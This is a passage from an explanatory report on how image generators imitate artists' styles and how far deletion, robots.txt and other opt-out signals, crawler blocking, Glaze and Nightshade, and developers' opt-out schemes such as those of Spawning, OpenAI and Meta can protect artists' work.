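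The exact figures are less reliable. A year earlier, in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) had put the threshold for classical artists in Stable Diffusion 1.1 at 112, little more than a third of the later figure. They then changed the scoring to compare each imitation with the ten most similar training pictures instead of all of them, which may account for some of the difference. The estimate for modern artists changed little, from 198 to 208.

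The method also assumes that the model learns equally well from every picture of a subject. Verma and colleagues found exceptions among the celebrities. One had 706 pictures in the training data but appeared alone in only six, and the model imitated her poorly. An illustrator whose pictures mostly appear in small collages might be similarly hard to imitate. The threshold also describes a whole group of artists. Verma and colleagues say their method can estimate it for art styles in general but not for Van Gogh's in particular.

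### Whether an artist can get below the threshold

Suppose the threshold for imitation is 208 pictures, and leaving Instagram in time would keep 100 of an artist's pictures out of the next training set. An artist with 5,000 pictures in the set would still have 4,900, and the model could imitate their style as well as before. An artist with 60 pictures was already below the threshold. An artist with 260 would drop to 160, and the model might no longer produce a recognisable imitation when prompted with only the artist's name.

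So leaving could matter for artists who are fairly well known but not famous, and for those at the start of their careers. If an artist has 150 pictures in the training data and would otherwise post 200 more over the next four years, withholding those 200 might keep the artist below the threshold, provided that customers and fans don't post them instead.

These figures refer to pictures in the training set, which excludes many pictures on the web. About 12% of the images LAION found ended up in LAION-5B. At that rate, 208 training pictures would correspond to roughly 1,700 on the web, though polished artwork probably passes the filters more often than average. An artist could nearly reach that number with 40 paintings that each have 40 copies online, if near-identical copies counted as much as different paintings, which is doubtful.

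Artists would also have trouble finding out how many of their images a model was trained on. The study depended on public training data, and most current developers don't publish theirs. Even when the data is public, counting by name can miss images. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa seemed to have only 19 pictures in the training data, yet the model imitated him well, and the researchers found another 15,850 under "Mossa". An illustrator who uses a real name on one site and a handle on another could undercount in the same way.

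Developers who use another model to write new captions for training images may remove artists' names from the captions. An image generator could then need more of an artist's pictures before the name works as a prompt, or the name could stop working at all. The generator could still learn what the pictures look like, and a user could still try to describe the style in words. Some developers also refuse prompts that name living artists or try to remove a style after training, but these protections are different from the generator never having learned the style.

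### Fine-tuning on a few pictures

Anyone with a model's weights and a suitable computer can fine-tune it on a small set of chosen images, without the original developer's help. A common technique called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W'=W+BA$$

$W$ is one of the model's tables of weights. If it has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. $B$ could have 1,000 rows and four columns, and $A$ four rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying $B$ by $A$ gives a table the same size as $W$, but the software adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The adjusted numbers fit in a small file that people can share and add to their own copy of the model.

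To learn a style this way, an imitator collects some of the artist's pictures, describes what each one shows, and adds an invented word to every description, so the artist's real name never has to appear. A picture of a fox might be described as "a fox asleep under a hedge in the style of V*". The imitator then trains the model further on these pictures and descriptions, much as it was originally trained. Afterwards, the prompt "a lighthouse in the style of V*" produces a lighthouse in roughly the artist's manner.

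Fine-tuning repeats each picture many times, which makes memorisation much more likely than in the original training. For example, 2,000 training steps on 20 pictures, with one picture per step, use each picture 100 times. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a way to recover training pictures from fine-tuned models that people have shared online. If an imitator has published the model file, an artist may therefore have a better chance of proving that their work was used than with a large commercial generator.

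### A generator that learned from photographs

If fine-tuning worked only because the original model had already trained on plenty of art, artists could weaken it by keeping art out of training sets. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning depends on that earlier training by building a generator trained almost entirely on photographs.

The researchers started with a large photograph collection and removed pictures whose captions or appearance suggested art, which left 9.11 million. To read captions, they used a model trained only on text instead of CLIP, which had itself trained on pictures of art. When they inspected 10,000 of the remaining pictures by hand, about 70 contained some kind of art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, compared with 315 before filtering. They found no paintings, but a sample of that size still allows for a rate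 of up to about three in 10,000, so as many as 2,700 paintings could have remained in the full collection. That is far less art than in the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the researchers estimate that a third of the pictures contained artwork.

They then taught the model the styles of 17 artists, using LoRA and between nine and 50 paintings per artist, 22 on average. The training had two aims:

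$$L=L_{\text{style}}+50\,L_{\text{content}}$$

$L_{\text{style}}$ is the usual error in estimating the noise on one of the paintings, with the invented word in the caption. $L_{\text{content}}$ measures how far training has moved the model's estimate when the word is absent. If training moves that estimate from 0.20 to 0.22 at some point, the loss grows by 50 × 0.0004, or 0.02. This resembles unlearning in reverse, because the model gains a style while its other behaviour stays the same.

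Ren and colleagues showed people three paintings by an artist and asked which of two generated pictures matched the style better, collecting 2,242 answers from 42 people. People chose the fine-tuned photograph model's picture 76.2% of the time over one from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. The model performed about as well as Stable Diffusion with the same kind of fine-tuning. People usually chose real paintings over generated pictures, picking the photograph model's pictures 17.5% of the time and Stable Diffusion's 11.1%.

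This is strong evidence that an imitator needs only a few of an artist's pictures, and that the original training set needs hardly any art. The evidence is limited mainly by the choice of artists and models. The researchers chose artists with distinct styles and picked paintings that were consistent in colour, brushwork and content. A less consistent portfolio might be harder to learn. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was also a fairly weak model to compare against, even in 2024, and a better one might have imitated these artists from their names alone.

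Verma and colleagues needed 250 pictures when they fine-tuned a model, more than the nine to 50 paintings that Ren and colleagues used, but the two experiments had different purposes. Verma and colleagues wanted to check a threshold for ordinary training and used a different test of success, while Ren and colleagues chose their pictures and method to learn a style efficiently. An impersonator would do the same, so the lower figure is the relevant one for artists, unless they have altered their posted pictures in a way that disrupts fine-tuning.

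Ren and colleagues present the experiment as a way to build generators that learn from photographs and then add only the styles of artists who agree. But they also recognise that if a few examples are enough, restricting training data may not protect a style. Both readings are right. A developer who wants to respect artists can build such a model without much loss, but others can use the same technique, without consent, on any artist with 20 visible pictures.

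### Working from a reference image

A user can work from a reference image without training anything. In one common method, the program adds noise to the picture and then removes it under a new caption. At noise level 250, a good deal of the fox is still visible, so the caption "a fox in the snow" might produce a fox with the same pose and composition. More noise gives the caption more influence and leaves less of the original. Other methods add no noise to the picture, but convert it into numbers that describe it and use them at every step of generation. This can carry over the colours and brushwork while changing the subject.

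Ren and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this depends on earlier training. They compared their fine-tuned model with StyleAligned, a method that transfers a style to new pictures without fine-tuning. On an automatic measure of style, StyleAligned scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 with the model trained on photographs. People also preferred the Stable Diffusion version of StyleAligned to the researchers' own method, which they chose in only 31.5% of the comparisons.

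This kind of imitation would work noticeably worse if a developer left all art out of the original training set, but the art doesn't have to be by the artist being imitated. A model trained on a million watercolours by other people can already imitate a single watercolour by someone new. An artist who has kept every picture out of training therefore gets little protection from this.

### The cases of Matty Burnham and Andrew Scott

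CNN's report of November 2026 has little detail on how Matty Burnham's impersonator worked. According to BNN Bloomberg, which carried the report, Burnham traced the Pinterest account behind the AI versions of his watercolours to Ho Chi Minh City but doesn't know who ran it. He says that fake AI art profiles have hundreds of thousands of followers who mistake them for real artists, and that the profiles send people to websites with shops and advertisements.

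Andrew Scott sent his imitator a private message in September, according to 凤凰网's *AI仿作播放5000万次，被抄的艺术家只能看着它继续抄* (2026), a Chinese account of the CNN report. The imitator replied and admitted using Scott's work as the starting point for AI painting videos. After Scott explained how this could damage his livelihood, the imitator unfollowed him and kept making the videos.

The imitator's admission makes it likely that they used Scott's pictures directly, either as reference images or for fine-tuning. Video generators can typically animate an uploaded still picture, which would fit the description and take very little effort. Typing Scott's name into a generator fits the description less well. There is no such admission in Burnham's case. "AI versions" of particular watercolours suggests that the impersonator copied individual pictures, but a fine-tuned model could also have produced close variations.

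The reports don't name the software or show whether either artist's work was in its training set. They also don't show that Meta's own training on public posts had anything to do with the copying. In both cases the platforms mattered mainly because they gave the imitators an audience. Burnham and Scott could have good reasons to leave Instagram or Facebook, but stopping Meta from training on their pictures would probably not have prevented what happened to them.

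### Which kinds of copying deletion can prevent

Deletion is most useful against copying that needs many pictures, and least useful against copying that needs one.

| Kind of copying | Pictures the model or imitator needs | What deletion can do |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy from memory | Usually 100 or more copies of one picture, occasionally a single copy | Prevents it if the picture was on one page and nobody had collected it, but does little for a widely copied picture |
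| Imitation by name | Roughly 200 to 400 in the older models tested | May keep a moderately known artist below the threshold in future models |
| Fine-tuning | Nine to 50 in Ren and colleagues' experiment | Helps only if very few pictures remain visible elsewhere |
| Reference image | One | Nothing while any usable copy is visible or saved |

An artist with 400 pictures on Instagram and 20 on a portfolio site could remove 95% of the visible work by deleting the Instagram account. That might make it much less likely that a future model can imitate the artist by name. But an impersonator could still fine-tune a model on the remaining 20 pictures, or upload the best one to an image generator. To prevent this, the artist would have to take down the portfolio too, and that would work only if nobody had already saved pictures from it.

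Deletion does protect new work from all four kinds of copying, as long as the artist shows it to nobody who might post it. An impersonator can imitate the style of the fox from an old copy but can't reproduce a painting that has never left the studio. This may work for an artist who sells originals to a few collectors, but an illustrator who has to show new pictures to find customers gives imitators a usable reference image with each one.

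## Signals and barriers that artists and websites can set

An illustrator who has to keep new pictures visible can still try to influence which programs collect them, using signals or barriers. A signal is a machine-readable request that a crawler's operator may follow or ignore. A barrier is meant to stop the program from getting a usable picture. Most of the tools available to artists are signals, though hosting companies sometimes describe them as barriers.

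### Where each signal sits

The most widely used signal is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website. The painter of the fox could put this one on a portfolio site:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /sketchbook/
```

A painter can use a robots.txt file to let Google's search crawler visit every page of their site. In the same file, they can ask GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, to stay off the whole site, and ask all other crawlers to stay out of the sketchbook folder. If a new AI company launches a crawler, only the rule for other crawlers will apply to it, so it may collect everything except the sketchbook until the painter hears about it and adds its name.

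A site can use robots.txt to ask crawlers not to visit, which isn't the same as asking a company not to train on its content. Google made that point in an October 2026 video, according to *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026). Google uses the same crawler for search and AI, so a site that refused it would also drop out of Google's search results. Google therefore accepts a second name in robots.txt, Google-Extended, which doesn't belong to any real crawler. A site can use it to refuse training of Google's Gemini models while staying in search, according to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026). It doesn't keep the site out of AI Overviews or AI Mode, the generated answers within Google's search.

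A website can also put a tag in the code of a single page. In 2022, the art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced two such tags, NoAI and NoImageAI, which websites can use to request that crawlers not use the page or its images for training. Liu and colleagues found NoAI on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024.

The same request can go in an HTTP header, a line of information that a server sends with each file. This helps with lists of image addresses such as LAION-5B. A developer who downloads the fox from such a list requests only the image file, so their software doesn't read any tag on the page around it. A header arrives with the image, although the software still has to check for it.

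Publishers can use the TDM Reservation Protocol to reserve their rights over text and data mining, the legal term in Europe for this kind of automated analysis. They can declare the reservation in a file at a fixed address on the site, in a header or in a page tag.

An artist who doesn't control a website can still put a signal in an image's metadata, the information stored inside the file. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, describes a field that shows whether the owner permits data mining. It also describes a statement permitting or refusing training, which can go into a C2PA manifest, a record of where a file came from.

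| Signal | Who can set it | What happens when a fan saves the picture and posts it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Whoever controls the website | Stays behind |
| NoAI page tag | The website, which may offer artists a setting | Stays behind |
| HTTP header | Whoever controls the server | Stays behind |
| TDM Reservation Protocol | Whoever controls the website or server | Stays behind |
| Embedded metadata | The artist | Goes with the file unless software removes it |

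Suppose the fan posts the fox on a forum. The forum's robots.txt then applies to that copy, and it may allow every crawler. A NoAI header is part of the original server's reply, so the fan's saved file doesn't contain it, although IPTC includes these headers among the signals that travel with an image. Embedded metadata stays with the file unless the forum strips it when making a smaller version, or the fan takes a screenshot, which creates a new file without the original's metadata.

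### What artists know and what their hosts allow

In a study of these tools presented at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference, Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, 87% of whom earned money from their art. More than half expected AI art to have a significant or severe effect on their careers, and 83% had already taken action. According to UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?*, a summary from the lead authors' university, 60% of artists had cut back on what they shared online and 51% shared only low-resolution images.

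Nearly all the artists (97%) wanted a way to block crawlers from their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it to these artists, three-quarters of those who understood said they would probably use it. However, 77% of the artists who were new to robots.txt doubted that AI companies would comply, and one participant asked why a "polite notice on a website" would stop companies that copyright had not.

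Of the 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most commonly because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over the file.

The researchers recruited through artists' professional networks and asked participants to pass the survey on, so worried artists are probably overrepresented in the sample. This may have inflated the reported demand for protection. It also makes the lack of awareness more striking, because these artists had more reason than most to look for such tools.

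The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites listed by two American artists' associations. More than 78% used one of eight hosting services, and they opened accounts with each service to see what artists could change.

| Host | What artists could do through robots.txt | Sites that refused any AI crawler there |
|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | Press a button to refuse AI crawlers | 17% |
| Wix, paid version | Edit the file | 0% |
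| Wix, free version | Nothing | 0% |
| ArtStation | Nothing | 0% |
| Shopify | Nothing | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio | Refuse search engines only | 0% |
| Weebly | Refuse search engines only | 0% |
| Carbonmade | Nothing, but the host refuses two AI crawlers for everyone | 100% |

These results depend much more on the hosts' choices than on the artists' wishes. Every Carbonmade site disallowed GPTBot and CCBot because the company had put that rule in the sites' robots.txt files. Paid Wix accounts gave artists the most control, but nobody had used it, and the researchers themselves found Wix's editing page confusing.

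Squarespace's button takes one click, yet only 49 of its 293 artists had pressed it. The survey respondents who said they would use robots.txt were mostly different people, and saying so in a survey takes no effort, but the gap between the two groups is still large enough to suggest that many Squarespace users didn't know about the button or didn't understand it. Squarespace's explanation can't have helped, because it told artists their site wouldn't be "scanned to train AI models" when the button only added ten names to robots.txt.

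### Which crawlers obeyed

Liu and colleagues tested which crawlers comply with robots.txt by setting up two small websites with text and images. One site's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. They logged every visit for six months, from September 2024 to March 2025.

Nine AI crawlers visited without being triggered by the researchers, and seven of them obeyed robots.txt, including GPTBot, CCBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and one of Meta's crawlers. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, downloaded the file but ignored it. The remaining crawler, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without checking the file, although it obeyed the file when the researchers triggered it in a separate test.

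Compliance was much worse among third-party apps inside ChatGPT. The researchers asked these apps to fetch pages from the test sites and identified 23 crawlers behind them. One obeyed robots.txt and 20 never requested it. These crawlers fetch pages for individual users, not mainly to collect training data, so they are a bigger problem for an artist worried about one person copying a picture than for one worried about training sets.

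The surveyed artists were therefore too pessimistic about the large companies, at least for crawlers that identify themselves. CCBot's compliance is especially useful because LAION built its list from Common Crawl's snapshots. But the test wouldn't have identified an AI crawler that pretended to be an ordinary web browser. It also couldn't show whether a company that stayed away from the site had obtained its pictures from somebody else.

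### What news publishers do

Publishers have staff who can edit robots.txt, and they use it far more than artists do. In 2026 IPTC checked about 500 publishers and found that 41% refused CCBot and 38% refused GPTBot. Half refused no AI crawlers, while about a quarter refused more than 20. Fewer publishers refused programs that specialise in pictures. Only 13% refused img2dataset, an open-source program for downloading images in bulk.

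Just 1.2% refused Bingbot, Microsoft's search crawler, which is understandable because a site that refuses it loses its visitors from Bing. But Bingbot also collected web images for Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6, so a publisher could refuse dozens of AI crawlers and still supply images to an image generator. IPTC says Bing also honours an older page tag, NoArchive, as an AI opt-out. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, warns that sites relying on NoArchive will lose this protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch to a new signal.

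Few publishers use signals other than robots.txt. Only nine publishers in the sample had a site-wide file for the TDM Reservation Protocol, and 4% of those refusing GPTBot had one. IPTC's guidance of March 2026 recommends 13 techniques for refusing data mining. An artist who wanted to be thorough would have to learn them all, and a developer who wanted to comply would have to check for each one.

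### The attempt to agree on one signal

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in January 2025 to agree on a common way to express these preferences. The group planned to submit its specifications in August 2025, but its history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* shows that the deadline moved to August 2026.

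The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that when the group asked for final comments, several participants objected that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout their systems, so a website that refused "AI" might be refusing search, translation and tools for blind visitors along with training. The group started again with categories based on purpose. In March 2026, its chair told an IETF meeting that the group had removed many of the disputed terms but made little progress between its special meetings.

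Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, propose two categories, training and search. Their August draft doesn't yet have the group's agreement. Under the scheme in IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), a website could put its preferences in robots.txt or in a header. To refuse training and permit search, it would write:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
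```

The August draft defines training as using something to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates content. This covers an individual who fine-tunes a model on 20 watercolours as well as a company that trains on a billion pictures. It doesn't cover reference images, because uploading one as an example doesn't change the model's parameters.

Small mistakes can cancel a refusal. If the painter wrote "Train-AI" with capital letters, software following the draft would record the preference as unknown. Under the draft, developers would then decide what to do. A contract can also override the signal. If the painter embeds a refusal in the fox picture's metadata and then posts the picture publicly on Instagram, Meta could argue that the painter agreed to training by accepting its terms.

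Keller and Thomson write that "preferences are not a security mechanism" and that their specification does not ensure that anyone follows those preferences.

Without waiting for the working group, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 30 October 2026 that they would honour a signal designed by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* keeps the usual robots.txt format but puts a purpose, such as AI training, where a crawler's name would normally go. One entry can then refuse training by every participating company, so a painter no longer has to keep a list of crawlers up to date.

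The proposal is one person's submission and has no formal standing at the IETF. But Cooper (2026) argues in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that support from companies this large could make it the standard in practice. She criticises the lack of a matching signal for search, since Google and Microsoft run almost the whole search market and could have made it easy for sites to accept search while refusing training.

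OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and says the company aims to implement the signal in the coming months. OpenAI says the signal covers "foundational generative AI training", which may be narrower than the IETF draft's definition. Meta, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs are not among the four companies. The signal has to go in robots.txt, so artists whose hosts don't let them edit that file will benefit only if the hosts add it.

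### Blocking crawlers and requiring a login

A barrier doesn't depend on the crawler operator's cooperation. The server checks each request and refuses to send the page if it recognises a crawler. A website can do this itself or pay a network company such as Cloudflare, which relays traffic between the site and its visitors. Liu and colleagues estimated that 14% of the 10,000 most popular websites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers in October 2024. Hardly any of those sites also refused the same crawlers in robots.txt.

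Cloudflare offers a one-click setting that blocks AI crawlers. Cloudflare didn't publish a list of the crawlers it blocks, so the researchers tested the setting on their own site and found that it blocked 17. Only 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites whose setting they could determine had turned it on. That figure dates from October 2024, soon after the launch, so use may well be higher now.

Blocking fails if the website doesn't recognise the crawler. Simple systems check the crawler's declared name, while more elaborate ones look for behaviour that distinguishes programs from people. Blocking also works poorly when a crawler collects pages for more than one purpose. A website can't admit Googlebot for search alone, so even a site with strong barriers has to ask Google not to train on its pages if it wants to stay in Google's search results.

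Requiring a login can keep out crawlers that the website doesn't recognise, but it also inconveniences ordinary visitors. Kerr (2026) reports in *There will definitely have to be some sort of restriction* that AI bots have repeatedly taken down the Game UI Database, an online collection of video game interfaces. Its founder, Edd Coates, is considering restricting access. An illustrator considering a login requirement would have to weigh how many art directors would create an account just to look at a portfolio.

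As a compromise, artists can show small previews publicly and keep the full-size files behind a login. This protects the detail needed to sell prints, but it is less effective against training. LAION discarded only images under 5 kilobytes, and a preview large enough to impress a client would normally exceed that. Someone could also use the preview as a reference image.

### Altering the picture with Glaze or Nightshade

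Researchers at the University of Chicago developed Glaze and Nightshade, two programs that change a picture before the artist posts it. A crawler can still take the file, but the changes are meant to make it less useful for training, or harmful to the model.

Glaze aims to stop people from copying an artist's style by fine-tuning a model. It makes small changes across a picture that people barely notice but that cause a model to misidentify the style. A model fine-tuned on altered watercolours might therefore produce something closer to oil paintings. Nightshade aims to make unauthorised training costly. It alters a picture of a fox so that a model trained on it learns the wrong meaning of the word "fox".

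Glaze and Nightshade both worked well in their developers' tests. In *Glaze* (2023), Shan and colleagues reported that the program disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% of the time against the countermeasures they tried. Their user studies involved more than 1,000 artists. In *Nightshade* (2023), Shan and colleagues found that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what the generator SDXL produced for a particular prompt. It is much harder to say how many would have to get past a commercial developer's filters and into its training set to have the same effect.

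Later research casts doubt on how long such protection lasts. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and similar tools and asked people to judge the resulting imitations. They concluded that a person with little expertise could overcome every tool they tested. Developers can improve the software, but artists can't update copies that other people have already saved, and an imitator can keep those copies and try again when better methods appear.

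Glaze may still stop a careless imitator, and it is one of the few measures that stays with a picture when a fan reposts it. Of the 169 surveyed artists who had taken action against AI, 71% used it. Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, two of Liu's co-authors on the survey, helped create Glaze, so its popularity among respondents may partly reflect the networks the team used to find participants.

### ArtStation's change of default

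ArtStation is a portfolio site for professional artists, particularly in video games. In *ArtStation Has New Owners*, Plunkett (2026) estimates that 90 to 95% of the portfolios he linked to in more than a decade of writing about game art were on ArtStation. In August 2026 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sold the site to KitBash, which makes tools for 3D artists.

Under Epic, ArtStation introduced the NoAI tag in December 2022, but artists had to turn it on themselves. ArtStation defended this in *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022), saying it didn't want to become a "gatekeeper with site terms that stifle AI research". In September 2026, the new owners reversed the default. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that every new project now carries the tag unless the artist removes it, and that ArtStation is adding it to existing projects too. ArtStation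 is also working with Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers.

Artists can tag their own pictures to refuse AI use, but ArtStation can also tag those of people who never read its announcements, have forgotten their passwords or have died. On Squarespace, 17% of artists refused AI crawlers when they had to turn on the setting themselves. ArtStation can get close to 100% by refusing on their behalf. It can also block crawlers from every portfolio at once, while artists can't block them from even their own portfolios because they don't control the server.

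Some of the package is older than the announcement suggests. Liu and colleagues had already found that ArtStation's terms ruled out licensing users' work for generative AI training, and that the site challenged automated visitors with a captcha-like test. The new default tag is still only a request. The barrier also has a gap, because ArtStation still admits ordinary search engines so that studios and clients can find people's work. That is sensible for a portfolio site, but the gap could let in Bingbot, and keeping Microsoft from training on what Bingbot collects would again depend on a signal.

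ArtStation acknowledges that it can't make public artwork impossible to scrape. It also can't recover what crawlers took earlier, and Plunkett assumes they have been scraping the site constantly for three years. He describes professional artists' reactions as mostly between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late". Foley (2026), in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*, reports that some artists asked why the site still allows generated pictures, which compete with theirs for attention, instead of banning them.

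### Moving to another platform or leaving altogether

Artists who stop posting online protect new work better than those who move from Instagram to ArtStation, provided that no client or collector posts it. Both groups stop giving Meta new pictures, but outside crawlers may still collect work posted on ArtStation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new painting has a 12% chance of reaching a training set from a public Instagram post, and that ArtStation's measures reduce this to 3%. Keeping the painting offline would reduce it to zero.

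For pictures that have already spread, adding a copy on ArtStation makes little difference. In the earlier example of seven copies of the fox, deleting the Instagram copy still left a 54% chance that another would reach a training set. Adding an ArtStation copy with a 3% chance would raise that to about 55%, a small increase in exchange for a page where clients can find the artist. Whether the artist adds that copy also matters little to an impersonator, who needs only one saved picture and can get past ArtStation's crawler blocking by visiting the page in a browser.

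An artist who keeps a page up can also use it to refuse training. Under Keller and Thomson's draft, a developer that receives conflicting preferences about the same item should apply the most restrictive one. If a developer found a picture of a fox on ArtStation with a refusal and on a fan's blog with permission, and recognised the two as the same picture, it should treat both copies as off limits. If the artist had deleted the ArtStation page, the developer would find only the fan's permission. The rule offers little protection at present, because the draft is unfinished and doesn't require developers to search for other copies. An artist who wants to rely on this rule would do better to keep one clearly marked page than to delete them all.

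An artist who moves also has to trust the new platform to keep its promises. ArtStation changed its default within weeks of getting a new owner, and a future owner could change it back just as quickly.

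## Opt-out and consent schemes run by AI developers

A refusal on a website covers only that website. Some AI developers have offered artists more direct ways to refuse, and a few have trained image generators on pictures they had permission to use. How much an opt-out scheme helps an artist depends on who may use it, what they must submit, whether it covers copies on other sites, whether it affects existing models, and whether people outside the company can check that it works.

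### Spawning's registry and Stability AI's promise

In 2022 Spawning, a start-up founded by artists, launched the website Have I Been Trained? Anyone could search the pictures listed in LAION-5B, select their own and add them to a Do Not Train Registry, which developers could consult before training. Stability AI promised to respect these refusals in training Stable Diffusion 3. According to TCAI, an American group that campaigns for AI transparency, Hugging Face also agreed to honour the registry.

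Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that the registry had collected refusals for more than 80 million works by March 2023. Only about 40,000 came through the website. Platforms such as ArtStation and large rightsholders such as Shutterstock, a stock-picture agency, supplied the rest. Shutterstock also sells pictures to AI developers for training, so its refusals partly protected that business and aren't good evidence of what each photographer wanted.

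Spawning later added quicker methods, which it describes in *One Size Does Not Fit All*. The owner of a website can register the whole domain by emailing from an official address, and the registration covers anything they add later. It doesn't cover copies on other sites, or files that the owner's site displays but another company hosts. For those, Spawning made a browser extension that lets artists register pictures wherever they find them. The painter of the fox could register the portfolio site in a few minutes but would still have to find the copies on Pinterest, the blog and the forum.

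The promise could not affect earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. It was also hard to verify, because Stability AI didn't publish the training set for Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024. An artist could confirm that a picture was in the registry but not that Stability AI had left it out of the training set. *How do data owners say no?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied how owners signal their wishes in a web-scraped collection of captioned pictures, which was possible because the collection's builders had made it public.

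The registry's public site was under maintenance by April 2026, according to *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile in an online catalogue of data-licensing projects. Even when the site works, a refusal recorded there has an effect only if developers choose to check for it.

### OpenAI's form and the missing Media Manager

OpenAI put a removal form online when it released its image generator DALL-E 3 in autumn 2023, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 now available for paid ChatGPT accounts, artists can opt out*. Artists had to submit each picture separately with a detailed description. At three minutes per picture, an artist with 400 pictures would have needed 20 hours. The Decoder reported that removals applied only to the next model and that OpenAI would not disclose how many artists had complained. Some artists told Bloomberg the process resembled a "charade".

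In May 2024 OpenAI announced a much more ambitious scheme called Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their works and say whether OpenAI could train on them. In *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), OpenAI conceded that robots.txt was an incomplete solution, because many creators don't control the websites where their work appears and other people repost it. It planned to use machine learning to recognise creators' works across many sources. A month later OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that it was exploring ways to exchange preferences with other organisations, which could have spared artists from refusing each developer separately.

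In principle, OpenAI's planned opt-out system was the best of the schemes, since it would have been open to artists without websites and could have covered copies of their work they didn't know about. OpenAI aimed to have it ready by 2025 but missed the date. A former employee told TechCrunch "I don't remember anyone working on it", according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025).

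OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page from summer 2026, also doesn't list Media Manager among its controls. Website owners can refuse the crawler GPTBot, and people in certain jurisdictions can object to the use of their personal information. OpenAI judges those objections case by case and may ask for web addresses or examples of a model's output. That procedure suits someone whose personal details keep appearing in ChatGPT's answers better than a painter whose work is on other people's blogs.

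The shared signal that OpenAI endorsed on 30 October 2026 is also for website operators. OpenAI therefore again offers mainly the kind of control it called incomplete in 2024.

### Meta's objection form

Meta's form is much easier to use, for those who have access to it. Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026) cites Norway's data protection authority as saying that it takes no more than a minute, that giving a reason is optional, and that Meta has said it accepts every objection. The form improves on an older Meta form for data from outside its platforms. Spawning criticised that older form for requiring proof that a model's output contained the user's personal information.

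The current form is available in the EU and the UK, and Norwegians can use it too. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes two Instagram users who objected and received emails saying Meta had approved their requests. Cole, whose accounts are American, tried making her computer appear to be in London and in Belgium. Each time, the option to object appeared, but choosing it led to an error page saying the form was only for people in certain regions. She suspected that Meta goes by where someone created the account, and asked the company to clarify.

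The objection covers only what the user posts. Tobias Judin of the Norwegian authority told Digi.no that material other people post about someone stays available for training unless those people object too. He considers it almost impossible for people to be sure that Meta isn't using their personal data, even after they object and delete both their Facebook and Instagram accounts. The same limit applies to the fox if a fan has posted it.

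Users have to log in to fill in the form, so an artist who deletes an account first can no longer object this way. Objecting before leaving takes a minute and might keep the pictures out of training during the months Meta may take to delete them. However, an approval email doesn't show what happened to copies in a stored training collection.

Public outcry has sometimes worked faster than individual objections. On 8 July, Scripps News' *Meta AI image tool can use public Instagram posts* (2026) reported that Meta had automatically opted in every public Instagram profile when it launched Muse Image. Three days later, Kotzer's *Meta Removes Latest AI Integration On Instagram Following SAG-AFTRA Backlash* (2026) reported that Meta had withdrawn the feature after the American actors' union objected. The withdrawal didn't end training on public posts.

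### Google, xAI and Midjourney

Google-Extended, Google's opt-out for websites, covers both training and what Rijo calls grounding, in which Gemini consults web pages to support an answer. An artist whose work is only on Instagram can't use it. Compliance is also hard to check from outside, because Google's ordinary crawler visits a site whether or not the site has refused training. Liu and colleagues could watch for visits from OpenAI's GPTBot.

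Google plans to adopt the shared signal in 2027 and keep Google-Extended alongside it, according to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグル、AI学習拒否の共通シグナルをrobots.txtに2027年導入へ IETFで標準化議論*. As of 1 November, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had not begun to honour it. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, warns that a robots.txt rule for all crawlers won't count as the new signal. An artist who relies on such a rule will have to add a separate entry.

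In 2024 X introduced a setting that lets users opt out of having their posts used to train xAI's Grok. X initially set it to allow training for everyone. The setting covers only an account's own posts, so a painter who has never joined X can't use it to exclude a picture that a fan has posted there.

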